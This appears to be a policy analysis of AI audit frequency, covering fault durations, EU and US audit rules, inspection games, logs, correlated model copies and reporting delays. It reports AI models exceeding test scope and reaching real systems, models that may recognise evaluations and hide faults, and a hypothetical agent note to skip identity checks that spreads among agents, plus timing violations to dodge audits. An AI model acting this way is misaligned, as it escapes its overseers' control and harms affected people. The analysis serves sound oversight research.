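Very short faults rarely leave a record unless they are conspicuous. The Grok faults lasted hours but were recorded because the posts were public and offensive. If a shop's chatbot quoted the wrong refund terms for an afternoon, nobody would write a post-mortem.

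Long, hard-to-notice faults are missing because nobody has found them yet, and perhaps nobody will if the provider retires the model first. Other faults have no known start date. The October investigation of Codex found a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions, but Tibo does not say when it began. Even a fault with a known start date can have an older cause. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a related problem. The workaround inadvertently hid the compiler bug until engineers removed the workaround in August 2025.

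Incident databases built from news reports are even less suited to measuring duration. The OECD's entry *Grok AI Spreads Politically Biased and Antisemitic Content After 'Improvements'* (2025) groups articles about Grok's behaviour. It is dated 6 July, a day before the update that xAI blamed, so it may combine posts with different causes.

The median is too high because short faults are missing and too low because long ones are, and the published cases do not show which effect is larger. Regular checks that do not wait for complaints would help, although they would still be more likely to catch long faults than short ones (length bias). The hourly checks of 189 endpoints come closest to this, but they record when a model changed, not whether the change did harm or for how long.

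## How often AI systems are audited now

Most rules on AI audits set intervals of three months to a year, which is long compared with how long the recorded faults lasted. The median duration in the 11 dated cases was 15 days. A fault of that length has a 16 percent chance of coinciding with a quarterly snapshot audit and a 4 percent chance with a yearly one. Some audits, however, cover a whole period instead of a single moment. Other duties follow an event, such as a new model or a serious incident, or apply continuously.

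### The EU's yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to the largest online platforms and search engines. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. These rules cover ChatGPT's search function. According to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's law website, the audit duty starts four months after designation, so OpenAI does not have to commission an audit until around 31 December 2026.

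From then on, the company must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The law, as reproduced in Prighter's *Article 37 Independent audit*, excludes any auditor that has sold the company related services in the previous 12 months or has audited it for more than ten years in a row. The fee cannot depend on the result. If the auditor's opinion is anything less than "positive", the company has one month to say what it will do about the recommendations, or why it will not follow them.

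The company must also assess the risks of its service every year, and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It publishes a transparency report every six months. The European Commission's list of what these reports contain is mostly about content moderation, such as the error rate of automated moderation systems. The reports are not designed to show how often a chatbot gives bad answers.

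Under the detailed audit rules on EUR-Lex, the period each of these yearly audits covers must start no later than the end of the previous period, so even a five-day fault falls within some audit's period. The auditor may still not find it, because the audit assesses whether the company met its legal duties, and a company can have a sound process for assessing risks and still release a bad update.

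Nineteen providers published the first round of these audits at the end of 2024. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some reports disclosed compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves. A platform that sets a low benchmark can pass its yearly audit easily.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including hiring tools, to monitor them after release. This is the clearest requirement for continuous monitoring in any of these laws, but it does not apply yet. Changes agreed in May 2026 moved the deadline for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (Galdón-Clavell, 2026, *Applied and Filtered*).

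The duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, took effect in August 2025. Companies can sign a code of practice that explains how to meet them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes the code's approach as event-driven. Signatories evaluate their riskiest models throughout the models' lives, and run new evaluations when they increase the computing power used to train or run a model or give it new tools. They must update their report on a model when they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that a change has "materially undermined" the model's safety case.

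The code also requires a company to send the EU's AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed. The company must also review its overall safety framework at least every 12 months. It writes these reports itself, so they are closer to self-assessment than to an outside audit.

### Rules and commitments in the United States

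New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, which found that 5 percent of employers had published an audit and that 96 percent of the published audits reported passing results. Employers without a published audit may still be complying, because they decide for themselves whether their tool plays a large enough part in hiring to fall under the law. But employers with bad results have a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover their tool, so the published results are probably better than those of hiring tools overall.

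California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of the most advanced models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, the largest developers must send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. Kwon and Casper point out that nobody independently verifies these summaries. Developers must also review their safety frameworks every year, publish any material change to them within 30 days, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

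New York State's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has nearly the same quarterly and yearly duties but allows only 72 hours to report most incidents.

Outside auditors may soon play a larger part. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The agreement implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. The December deadline applies to hiring the auditors and does not specify how often they will conduct audits.

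Some companies have also set intervals for themselves. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every three months of fine-tuning progress and every sixfold increase in effective compute. Using both time and compute as triggers is sensible because a company that trains faster has to test more often, while one that only fine-tunes an existing model still has to test it. Both companies have since rewritten these policies.

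| Rule | Who is examined | Interval | Trigger | What is examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines, including ChatGPT from about 31 December 2026 | Outside audit and risk assessment yearly; transparency report every six months | Risky new feature | Compliance with the act |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of hiring tools and similar systems, from December 2027 | Continuous monitoring | Serious incident | The system in use |
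| EU code of practice | Signatories' riskiest general-purpose models | Model report every six months for the most capable; framework review yearly | Material change, serious incident | The company's own risk evaluations |
| Local Law 144 | Automated hiring tools in New York City | Outside audit yearly | None | Selection rates by group |
| SB 53 | Large developers of advanced models | Risk summary every three months by default; framework review yearly | New model, framework change, critical incident | The company's own risk assessments |

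### Audits on fixed dates

A fixed date gives auditors time to prepare and makes it harder for a company to put off an unwelcome audit. Strict independence rules are also easier to apply to one large engagement a year than to dozens of small ones at short notice. If auditors repeat the same tests, they can compare the results. *Auditing a Moving Target* did this and found that a model's preference for founders from elite universities had weakened over a year.

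A single audit can cover several past years if good records exist. Galdón-Clavell's firm, which sells audits, examined about 497,000 entries from a Barcelona public employment agency, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022. Over that period, the gap between men's and women's chances of being shortlisted narrowed from 6.5 percentage points to 1.3. She presents this as evidence for continuous monitoring, but yearly audits could track a gap that narrows by about one point a year. These two figures support her case only if the gap also had larger swings within years.

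The Barcelona audit also shows the limits of retrospective audits. Almost a quarter of the records did not include the candidate's gender, and the agency kept no record of which candidates the search software had left out. No auditor can recover that information now.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* reports that companies in other industries typically audit high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every 12 to 24 months, and low-risk areas every 24 to 36 months. According to the paper, this is probably not enough for leading AI companies, which release a major model roughly every 110 days. At that rate, about three major models would come out between yearly audits.

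The risks can change within months. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. In November it disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. A yearly audit plan written that summer could have been focused on the wrong problem by autumn. Professional standards require internal auditors to reassess the risks behind their audit plan at least yearly, and the accompanying guidance recommends a quarterly review. Reviewing the plan is an easy improvement, since a company can change what it audits next without auditing more often.

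Kwon and Casper argue that even quarterly reports, which they call "periodic snapshots of moving targets", are too slow for systems that companies use only internally. These systems have no customers who need a stable version, so staff can retrain them, connect them to other tools or make new variants at any time. In their example, a company assesses a system in January and then changes it daily in February. By March the system may have very different capabilities, but the company has had no duty to tell anyone.

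The argument is plausible but includes no measurements of how fast internal systems change. A shorter interval would also not solve the problem if the company itself has not understood what is happening. A quarterly summary at the end of June 2026 would have come while OpenAI's test agents were leaving messages for one another, but it could have included only what its writers knew.

### Audits that follow a change

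Auditing after a change makes sense because changes cause many faults. Most of the 11 dated faults began with an update or a new setting, although such faults are the easiest to date. A triggered audit also avoids spending money on a system that hasn't changed.

Under both the EU code and SB 53, the company decides which changes are large enough to count as material. Anthropic's routing error became much worse after a routine load-balancing change that few people would have called material.

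Small changes can add up too. Suppose a company changes an internal system every working day, and each change makes it 0.5 percent better at some dangerous task. No single change would trigger an audit, but after 63 working days, about a quarter, the system is 37 percent better. Kwon and Casper warn that companies could avoid reassessment this way if they judge each change in isolation. A partial remedy is to compare the current system with the version auditors last examined, rather than with the previous day's version. The company would still choose the threshold, but it could no longer stay below it by making many small changes.

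Speed is another difficulty. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* recommends ad hoc reviews for incidents and unexpected changes, and estimates that a limited-scope review takes six to eight weeks. Most of the dated faults would have ended before such a review did. Reviewers could still find out why the fault occurred and whether the repair worked, but the company would need a faster way to limit the harm. Unplanned reviews also add work for staff who may already be busy with the incident.

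### Monitoring between audits

Even a weak continuous monitor can catch short faults that audits on fixed dates would miss. A monitor that recognises only one in ten faults would catch 10 percent of those lasting a week, while a quarterly audit with a sensitivity of 80 percent would catch 6 percent. For faults that last a quarter, the audit would catch 80 percent and the monitor 10 percent. A company with both kinds of fault therefore has good reason to use both methods.

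Monitoring can also save work for the people being audited, because software collects the logs that auditors would otherwise request by hand. But it is expensive to set up, needs specialists many audit teams lack, and requires someone to check that the software works.

Rao and colleagues asked practitioners about other obstacles. In 2025 they held three workshops with more than 250 participants in total, from industry, universities and the US government, and reviewed 87 papers. They reported which problems people raised, but not how common each one is.

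Many participants did not know what to measure. They said they lacked trusted standards, baselines for comparison, and agreed thresholds for taking action. Often there is also no reliable record of the correct answer, or it arrives late and is expensive to produce. A monitor can check thousands of a chatbot's replies an hour for response time or offensive words, but it can detect a wrong refund term only if it has the current terms.

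Other obstacles come from how companies build and run their systems. A company may keep the logs for one AI product in several places, and a company using another provider's model often cannot see how the provider has changed it. The provider may not know what its customers use the model for. Logs can contain private conversations, so a company may be unable to share them with an outside auditor. Participants also mentioned competitive pressure, weak incentives to report incidents and a shortage of qualified staff.

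People may also be unable to keep up with a monitor's alerts. If software checked each of the 2,000 shops' assistants every hour and raised a false alarm in one check out of 1,000, staff would have 48 false alarms a day to investigate. The company could raise the alarm threshold, but the monitor would then miss more real faults. User feedback can also be biased. One participant warned that only unhappy users may respond to pop-up surveys.

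Rao and colleagues report questions about how often AI systems should be audited, but no answers. Participants asked whether the frequency should depend on time, events or both. Some wanted to know how often to re-evaluate a system, and one of the reviewed papers raises the question of when a developer can stop evaluating an old model.

### Matching the interval to the claim

Brundage and colleagues would set a separate frequency for each claim that an audit supports, based on how quickly what it describes changes. For the retailer's chatbot, an auditor might check once a year that somebody is responsible for keeping policy documents up to date. Each new model version would trigger new tests. Software would compare the chatbot's refund terms with the official ones every hour.

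They accept that audit intervals should depend on the size of the risk, the uncertainty about it and the level of confidence the audit is meant to provide, as well as on the speed of change.

Each audit certificate would also list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed the change. Certificates could also expire after a set time. Brundage and colleagues point to similar arrangements in aviation, where an organisation's approval must be amended if a change means it no longer meets the requirements.

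AI companies change their products much more often than aviation firms do, which could make such certificates hard to maintain. If a company released a major model every 110 days, and each release led to a six-to-eight-week review, its certificate would be in doubt 38 to 51 percent of the time. Customers might then ignore the warnings. Brundage and colleagues want companies to tell auditors about changes in advance, which would let much of the review happen before release, and they caution auditors against overreacting to small changes. They acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed on how large a change should require a new certificate. Their proposal therefore depends, as the current rules do, on a judgement about which changes are material, but an independent auditor would help make it.

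### The cost of more frequent audits

Brundage and colleagues estimate that the lightest grade of outside audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. Repeating the whole audit every quarter would therefore cost a company $1.2 million to $2.4 million a year. The largest AI companies could easily afford this, but a retailer with one chatbot could not. A repeat audit might cost less than the first, because the auditors would already know the company.

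For a large AI company, staff time may be the tighter limit on audit frequency. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* notes that each audit requires the teams under review to give interviews, find documents, demonstrate their processes and report on repairs. If an audit occupied a safety team for six weeks, quarterly audits would take up 24 weeks a year. The paper therefore recommends quarterly or half-yearly audits only for the highest-risk areas, or for a period after a serious incident.

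The paper also compares audits of three parts of a company's work. Audits of governance, such as who can stop a release, are the cheapest, and their findings stay valid the longest. Audits of the systems around a model, such as access controls and logging, come in between. Audits of the model's own behaviour cost the most and go out of date the fastest, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. If audit intervals matched the speed of change, the most expensive audits would also have to be the most frequent. Developers could reduce that cost by automatically rerunning their pre-release tests after release, but the existing tests missed most of the dated faults, so some of the money would be better spent on new ones.

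## Where AI audits differ from infection surveys

The formulas for survey timing assume that infections begin without notice, leave no record once they end, and occur independently of the survey dates. They also treat each person as a separate source of information and are most useful when results come back within days. Each of these conditions fails at least some of the time in AI audits, though some of the differences help the auditor.

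### Notice of a change

A company knows in advance when it will update its chatbot, whereas a survey team doesn't know when someone will catch influenza. Auditors can therefore test the new version before any customer uses it. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did this for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It had access to the model for 10 business days and ran five kinds of task, mainly to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. The nearest counterpart in epidemiology is quarantine for imported animals, where vets know the arrival date and can test the animals before they join a herd.

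The D/T rule gives a quarterly audit a one in 13 chance of catching a one-week fault, assuming that the fault begins at a random moment. The rule is less useful when a company knows in advance when faults are likely to begin. Suppose that 80 percent of one-week faults begin with an update, and that the company runs a perfect test two days after every update as well as auditing every quarter. It would catch all the faults that begin with an update and one in 13 of the rest, or about 82 percent overall.

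The 80 percent is only an illustration, and Vadlamani and colleagues describe several ways a system can go wrong without an update. The data it receives may drift, users may change their behaviour in response to its answers, people may find new uses for it, and it may depend on outside data sources or other automated systems. For example, if a courier redesigned its tracking page, the retailer's chatbot might start misreading delivery dates although nobody at the retailer had changed anything. The D/T rule still holds for faults like this.

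A test straight after an update can also come too early. The bug that deleted Claude Code's reasoning affected only sessions left idle for over an hour, so a short test of the new version would have missed it. Similarly, vets who test an animal on arrival can miss an infection it caught the day before, which is a good reason to test again later.

### Looking back through logs

Epidemiologists can test stored blood for an infection that nobody was looking for when the blood was drawn. Logs are the AI equivalent, and one advantage they have is that they can cover the whole period between two audits, not just the days on which someone took a sample.

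Logs lengthen the period that an audit covers, just as a longer examination does. If they go back R days, the chance of catching a fault rises from D/T to (D + R)/T, up to a maximum of 1. For a one-week fault and a quarterly audit, 30 days of logs raise the chance from 7.7 to 41 percent. Logs that go back the full 91 days cover the whole interval between audits. They also remove length bias and can show when each fault began and ended.

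An audit of stored records works only if the auditor searches the right records for the right thing. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company identified the three incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The scan missed a set of transcripts that staff came across in August while collecting material for METR. In these they found a fourth incident, from January. If the company had deleted its transcripts after six months, it would probably never have known about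 the fourth incident.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for web addresses and similar signs picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

This is reassuring, but less so than the size of the search suggests. The search found all four known incidents, but that is a small test of its sensitivity, since a search that catches 47 percent of incidents would have a 5 percent chance of finding all four. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search. Because the first scan looked for signs of internet access, it could easily have missed a different kind of fault in the same transcripts.

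Auditors need the old system as well as its logs to answer some questions. The logs might show which refund terms the retailer's chatbot quoted in February, but only a working copy of the February version could show how it would have answered a question that no customer asked. A laboratory can run a new test on stored blood, but a retailer that rents its model may be unable to keep a working copy, because the provider can retire the model.

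Companies may also never have recorded what an auditor needs. In the Barcelona hiring audit, the agency's staff chose the search keywords and drew up the shortlists, but did not record which keywords they used or why they selected one candidate over another. Galdón-Clavell therefore could not examine either step for any of the five years.

Logs are much less useful against failures that spread. If an auditor reads them only every 13 weeks, a harmful instruction can pass from one assistant to the next for up to 13 weeks before the auditor sees it, even if the logs record every step.

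### A thousand copies of one model

A survey team learns less from testing ten people in one household than from testing one person in each of ten households, because people who live together tend to catch the same infections. Copies of an AI model are usually more alike than members of a household.

Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size. Suppose that an auditor has N results and that any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be if the results were independent. The N results are therefore worth only as much as

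N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 1,000 copies and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1,000 divided by 500.5, or about 2. Testing more copies hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ.

If each of the 2,000 shops loads its own policy documents, a random sample of 100 shops can estimate how many have the wrong refund terms today, just as a survey of 100 people can estimate how many have influenza. But if the fault is in a model that all the shops share, either every copy has it or none does. Testing one copy is then as informative as testing all 2,000, and neither would show how often the model develops faults over a year. The rule for the prevalence of a spreading failure at first detection, rT/N, also does not apply to a shared fault, because the fault does not spread gradually and increasing N would not reveal it any sooner.

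Auditors can recover most of the lost information by varying their questions. Suppose a model always gives wrong answers to the same 10 percent of customers' questions. An auditor who asks 1,000 copies the same question learns only about that question, but asking one copy 1,000 different questions, drawn at random from real conversations, gives 1,000 independent results. If a model answered all 1,000 correctly, the usual upper limit of 3/N would apply, and the auditor could be 95 percent confident that the model fails on fewer than 0.3 percent of questions.

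Repeating a question can be useful because a model may respond differently to the same input. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security exercise that the UK AI Security Institute ran with Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a single run has a 79 percent chance of missing the behaviour, while 13 runs have a 95 percent chance of showing it at least once. But further runs of the same exercise would reveal little about how often the model does this in other tasks.

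An auditor with a fixed budget has to choose between repeating questions and asking new ones. If the correlation between repeats of a question is 0.5, asking 100 questions ten times each gives as much information as 182 independent tests, while asking 1,000 questions once each gives as much as 1,000.

Varying the questions helps an auditor find only faults that depend on the question. The auditor would also have to vary accounts, platforms and times of day to find a fault like Anthropic's routing error, which affected only some servers. Vadlamani and colleagues point to statistical methods for fairness audits that do not require independent data. These methods can give a valid margin of error, but the auditor would still have no information about servers the audit never reached.

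### One repair for every copy

Restoring an earlier version of an AI model can fix the copies that are already faulty as well as prevent further faults. Closing a contaminated well during an outbreak prevents further cases from that source, but people who have already drunk the water may still fall ill. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o for all ChatGPT users, whereas no health service can cure an infection in a whole population in a day.

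The case for early detection is stronger when the fault is in a model that many shops share. If a mistake would last 100 days without intervention, an auditor who finds it on day 14 prevents 86 days of wrong answers. This spares one shop if the mistake is in a document that only that shop loaded, and all 2,000 shops if it is in the shared model.

More harmful faults justify a shorter audit interval. If faults last until an audit finds them, they last half the interval T on average, so the expected harm is proportional to T. The cost of auditing is proportional to 1/T. The total of harm and auditing cost is lowest when T is proportional to one over the square root of the harm a fault does per day. A fault that does four times as much harm per day therefore justifies auditing twice as often.

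But a rollback restores only what the company controls centrally, so a harmful instruction in the assistants' shared notes would survive a change of model. If staff cleaned up 200 affected assistants but missed two, and the number affected doubled every week, there would be 200 again in less than seven weeks. A rollback also can't take back an email an assistant has sent or a refund it has promised. And it may not reach everyone at once. Anthropic's repair of the routing error took another 12 days to reach all of its own platforms.

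### When the company knows the date

A company that knows the date of an audit can postpone a risky change or assign extra staff to check the system that week, whereas people can't time an influenza infection to avoid a survey. The nearest counterpart in health research is the observation of hospital staff, who may wash their hands more often when they are being watched. A similar response to monitoring may explain why US air pollution was higher on days when monitors with a published schedule were off. AI developers often have more control than advance notice alone would give them. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of outside assessments that use non-public information, and whether the results are published.

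In an inspection game, an inspector with a limited number of visits tries to catch an operator who gains from breaking a rule. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, when they began to analyse arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later applications to accounting and environmental protection. The basic result is that the inspector should not visit on a predictable date, because an operator who knows the date can begin the violation just afterwards.

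*Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) analyses a case with one inspection during a period and a perfect one at the end. The operator wants a violation to go undetected for as long as possible. Suppose the period is a year and the first inspection is also perfect. If the operator knows its date, the inspector's best choice is the middle of the year, and the violation goes undetected for six months. If the inspector instead picks the date at random, using the best probabilities, the operator can expect the violation to go undetected for no more than 1/e of the year, about 4.4 months, whenever the violation starts. Under those probabilities, the inspector never visits in the last 37 percent of the year, because a visit so close to the final inspection would save little time.

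Rothenstein and Zamir also allow for tests that miss violations. In their model, if there are no false alarms, the operator can expect a violation to go undetected for a fraction e^(−s) of the year, where s is the test's sensitivity. That fraction is 45 percent if the sensitivity is 80 percent and 90 percent if it is 10 percent, so surprise audits achieve little without a sensitive test.

The calculation assumes that the operator does not notice an inspection unless it raises an alarm. In practice, a company will usually know that auditors have visited and can count how many visits remain. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves a version in which the operator has this information and an inspection catches only a violation in the same time period. Suppose there are four inspections in 12 months, the operator plans one violation, and the penalty for being caught equals the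 gain from an undetected violation. If the operator knows the inspection months, it chooses another month and keeps the whole gain. The best random strategy starts with a 29 percent chance of an inspection in the first month, and the inspector then adjusts the chance each month according to how many inspections and months are left. This reduces the operator's expected gain to 42 percent of the gain from an undetected violation.

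Von Stengel finds that if the inspector can commit to this strategy in advance, the operator obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. After the last inspection, nothing deters the operator. An audit contract that promises exactly four surprise visits a year has the same weakness.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, uses both announced and unannounced inspections. Its standard safeguards agreement, from 1972, allows it to carry out some routine inspections without notice on the principle of random sampling. Mixing the two also makes sense for AI audits. Announced visits give staff time to find documents and arrange interviews, while random ones make it risky to count on going uninspected between announced visits. Random timing also helps auditors catch faults that a fixed schedule could keep missing because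 they recur in step with it.

Most AI faults, however, are accidents, such as the wrong refund terms. The ordinary D/T rule applies to them because nobody timed them to fall between two audits. Inspection games apply where the company has a choice and something to gain.

Unannounced audits also do not help if the model behaves differently whenever it is tested. The test then has low sensitivity, and more audits may help very little. If each audit had an independent 10 percent chance of revealing a fault, ten audits would have a 65 percent chance. But if the model recognised the test and hid the fault every time, the chance would stay at zero. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

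### Results that arrive months later

AI audits take much longer to produce results than swab tests, which a laboratory can usually complete within days. Even that delay can matter, as Comin and colleagues found in their turkey simulations.

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, covers its models as of 15 July. METR reviewed the claim that the risk from misaligned models was low and published its review on 20 October, 97 days after that date. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" because they relied only on the company's report. Their best guess was that the risk had been low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. A conclusion based on limited capabilities is out of date once a much more capable model arrives.

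METR had far more access to internal data when it reviewed another part of the same report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public got this warning only when the review was published, 113 days after 15 July. Anthropic probably knew METR's view sooner, because it had the right to redact non-public information before publication.

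Two other METR publications were faster. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 within a month. METR's observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 were almost seven weeks old when it published them (METR, 2026), and it had already released a more recent assessment based on much more internal information.

| What METR assessed | Date of the claim or observations | Publication | Delay |
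|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk, Opus 4.6 | 11 February 2026 | 12 March | 29 days |
| Mythos 5.2 before release | 23 September 2026 | 9 November | 47 days |
| Misalignment risk, July models | 15 July 2026 | 20 October | 97 days |
| Automated research risk, July models | 15 July 2026 | 5 November | 113 days |

Part of the delay for the July models was the time Anthropic took to write its own report. Even so, developers can release several models in the time a review takes. If a developer released four models every seven weeks, a 97-day review would appear about eight releases later. Some releases are small changes, so this count exaggerates how outdated the findings would be, but some findings would no longer describe the product people were using.

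The delay makes the survey results about spreading failures more relevant. If a failure began in one of the 2,000 shops and the number affected doubled every week at first, then grew more slowly towards the end, it would reach nearly 90 percent of them in 97 days. Auditing weekly instead of every four weeks would shorten the average wait for an audit by only ten or eleven days. A company whose audit results take three months should therefore speed up reporting before paying for more audits.

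Waiting can make a conclusion more reliable, though. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research concluded that the risk was very low. METR (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate and would probably have rejected the conclusion on that basis. By the time METR's review appeared in May, however, there was further evidence, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. METR therefore agreed with the conclusion, although the model was months older by then.

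Auditors can at least state which period their findings cover. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives its assessment window as 16 February to 16 March.

A more ambitious remedy is to keep auditors inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and desks. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic did have a veto over the October review. Resident auditors could shorten the delay and would make it harder for a company to plan around a visit, but they might also come to depend on the goodwill of the people they work beside.

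### Formulas that survive and formulas that fail

Despite these many differences, the formulas for timing surveys can be useful for AI audits. They use only durations, rates and probabilities, so they apply to anything that begins, lasts for a time and ends, provided that their assumptions hold. Often an auditor only needs to put in different numbers.

| Formula | What to change for AI | Where it fails |
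|---|---|---|
| Prevalence: I × D | End D at the repair or rollback | Just after a fault appears in every copy at once |
| Chance of catching a fault: s × min(1, D/T) | Replace D with D + R if logs go back R days | Faults that begin with an update, or that someone times to avoid the audits |
| Rota bias: 2T/(T + 1) | Nothing, if faults are separate and last until found | Faults in a shared model |
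| Limit after a clean sample: 3/N | Replace N with the effective sample size | Faults that the test cannot show |
| Prevalence at first detection: rT/N | Multiply by e^(r × delay) to include the time before repair | Faults that do not spread from copy to copy |

An auditor who asked an AI system 100 questions ten times each and found no errors might use the formula 3/N, with N as 1,000, and report an upper limit of 0.3 percent on the error rate. Accounting for correlation between the repeats would put the limit nearer to 1 or 2 percent. The formula is still useful if the auditor reduces N to reflect that correlation.

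If a company deliberately starts a one-week violation the day after each quarterly audit, the D/T rule gives a 7.7 percent chance of catching it, but the true chance is zero. Correcting the rule's inputs can't fix this error. The auditor has to change the schedule and use an inspection game to calculate the chance of detection.

Schmidt and colleagues found that infrequent visits can measure illness almost as well as daily ones, but this finding also needs care when applied to AI audits. It relied on hundreds of children who mostly fell ill at different times. When a company's 2,000 shops all depend on one model, they share that model's faults, so for those faults the company has a sample of one rather than 2,000.

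## A worked comparison of audit schedules

Suppose a travel company runs 1,000 AI agents that answer customers and book trips. Four faults occur, with durations and growth rates chosen only for illustration:

- An airline's price feed contains a wrong baggage fee. Every agent quotes it until the airline corrects the feed three days later.
- An update makes every agent forget requests for wheelchair assistance in long conversations. If no test finds the fault, complaints lead to a repair after 35 days.
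- One agent saves a note telling it to skip the identity check before a refund. Other agents copy this shortcut, and the number using it doubles every three days at first. No agent drops it.
- All the agents give outdated visa advice to customers who write in Portuguese. The company's tests are all in English.

The company is choosing between four schedules. A yearly audit tests every agent on a single day, and a quarterly audit does the same every 91 days. We assume in their favor that both audits catch every fault that shows up in English.

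The third option is a daily automated check in which 20 randomly chosen agents answer the same questions. Each day, the questions have a 30 percent chance of revealing a fault that all the agents share. An agent with the refund shortcut uses it in 30 percent of its tests.

The fourth schedule is mixed. It keeps the daily check and adds a reliable test two days after each update, which covers only what the update could have affected. It also includes a deep audit of every agent on one random day each quarter.

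### What each schedule catches

The table gives the chance of catching each fault while it is present, assuming that the daily check's misses are independent.

| | Baggage fee (3 days) | Lost requests (35 days) | Refund shortcut | Visa advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 3/365 = 0.8% | 35/365 = 9.6% | Certain | 0 |
| Quarterly | 3/91 = 3.3% | 35/91 = 38% | Certain | 0 |
| Daily check | 1 − 0.7³ = 66% | 1 − 0.7³⁵ ≈ 100% | Certain | 0 |
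| Mixed | 1 − 0.7³ × (1 − 3/91) = 67% | 100% | Certain | 0 |

Even a perfect weekly snapshot would catch the wrong baggage fee only 3/7 of the time, or 43 percent. A daily check with a sensitivity of 17 percent would catch it as often.

This result depends heavily on the misses being independent. If the daily check misses the same faults every day, it catches 30 percent of all faults, however long they last. The quarterly audit, at 38 percent, would then be the better way to find the lost requests.

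The next table gives the average delay before a test finds a fault, for the faults it does find. The last column is the average share of agents using the refund shortcut when a test finds it. The baggage fee and the lost requests affect every agent from the start.

| | Baggage fee | Lost requests | Refund shortcut | Agents using the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 1.5 days | 17.5 days | 183 days | 92% |
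| Quarterly | 1.5 days | 17.5 days | 46 days | 67% |
| Daily check | 1.3 days | 2.8 days | 14 days | 4% |
| Mixed | 1.3 days | 1.4 days | 13 days | 3% |

When a yearly or quarterly audit catches a temporary fault, it does so on average halfway through the fault, after 1.5 days for the short fault and 17.5 days for the long one. The daily check first runs an average of half a day after a fault begins, and it needs an average of 1/0.3 = 3.3 attempts to find a long fault. The attempts after the first add 2.3 days, so the average delay is 0.5 + 2.3 = 2.8 days. In the mixed schedule, the test after the update finds the lost requests by day two, unless the daily check has already found them.

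The refund shortcut starts with one agent and grows at 0.69/3 = 0.23 a day. Allowing for the later slowdown, it reaches half of the agents around day 30. The rise before that day mirrors the levelling-off after it, so with audits T days apart, the average share of agents with the shortcut at an audit is about (T − 30)/T. This is 335/365 = 92 percent for the yearly audit and 61/91 = 67 percent for the quarterly one. For the daily check, the formula that Mastin and colleagues use for plant disease gives 0.23/(0.3 × 20) = 3.8 percent, or 38 agents.

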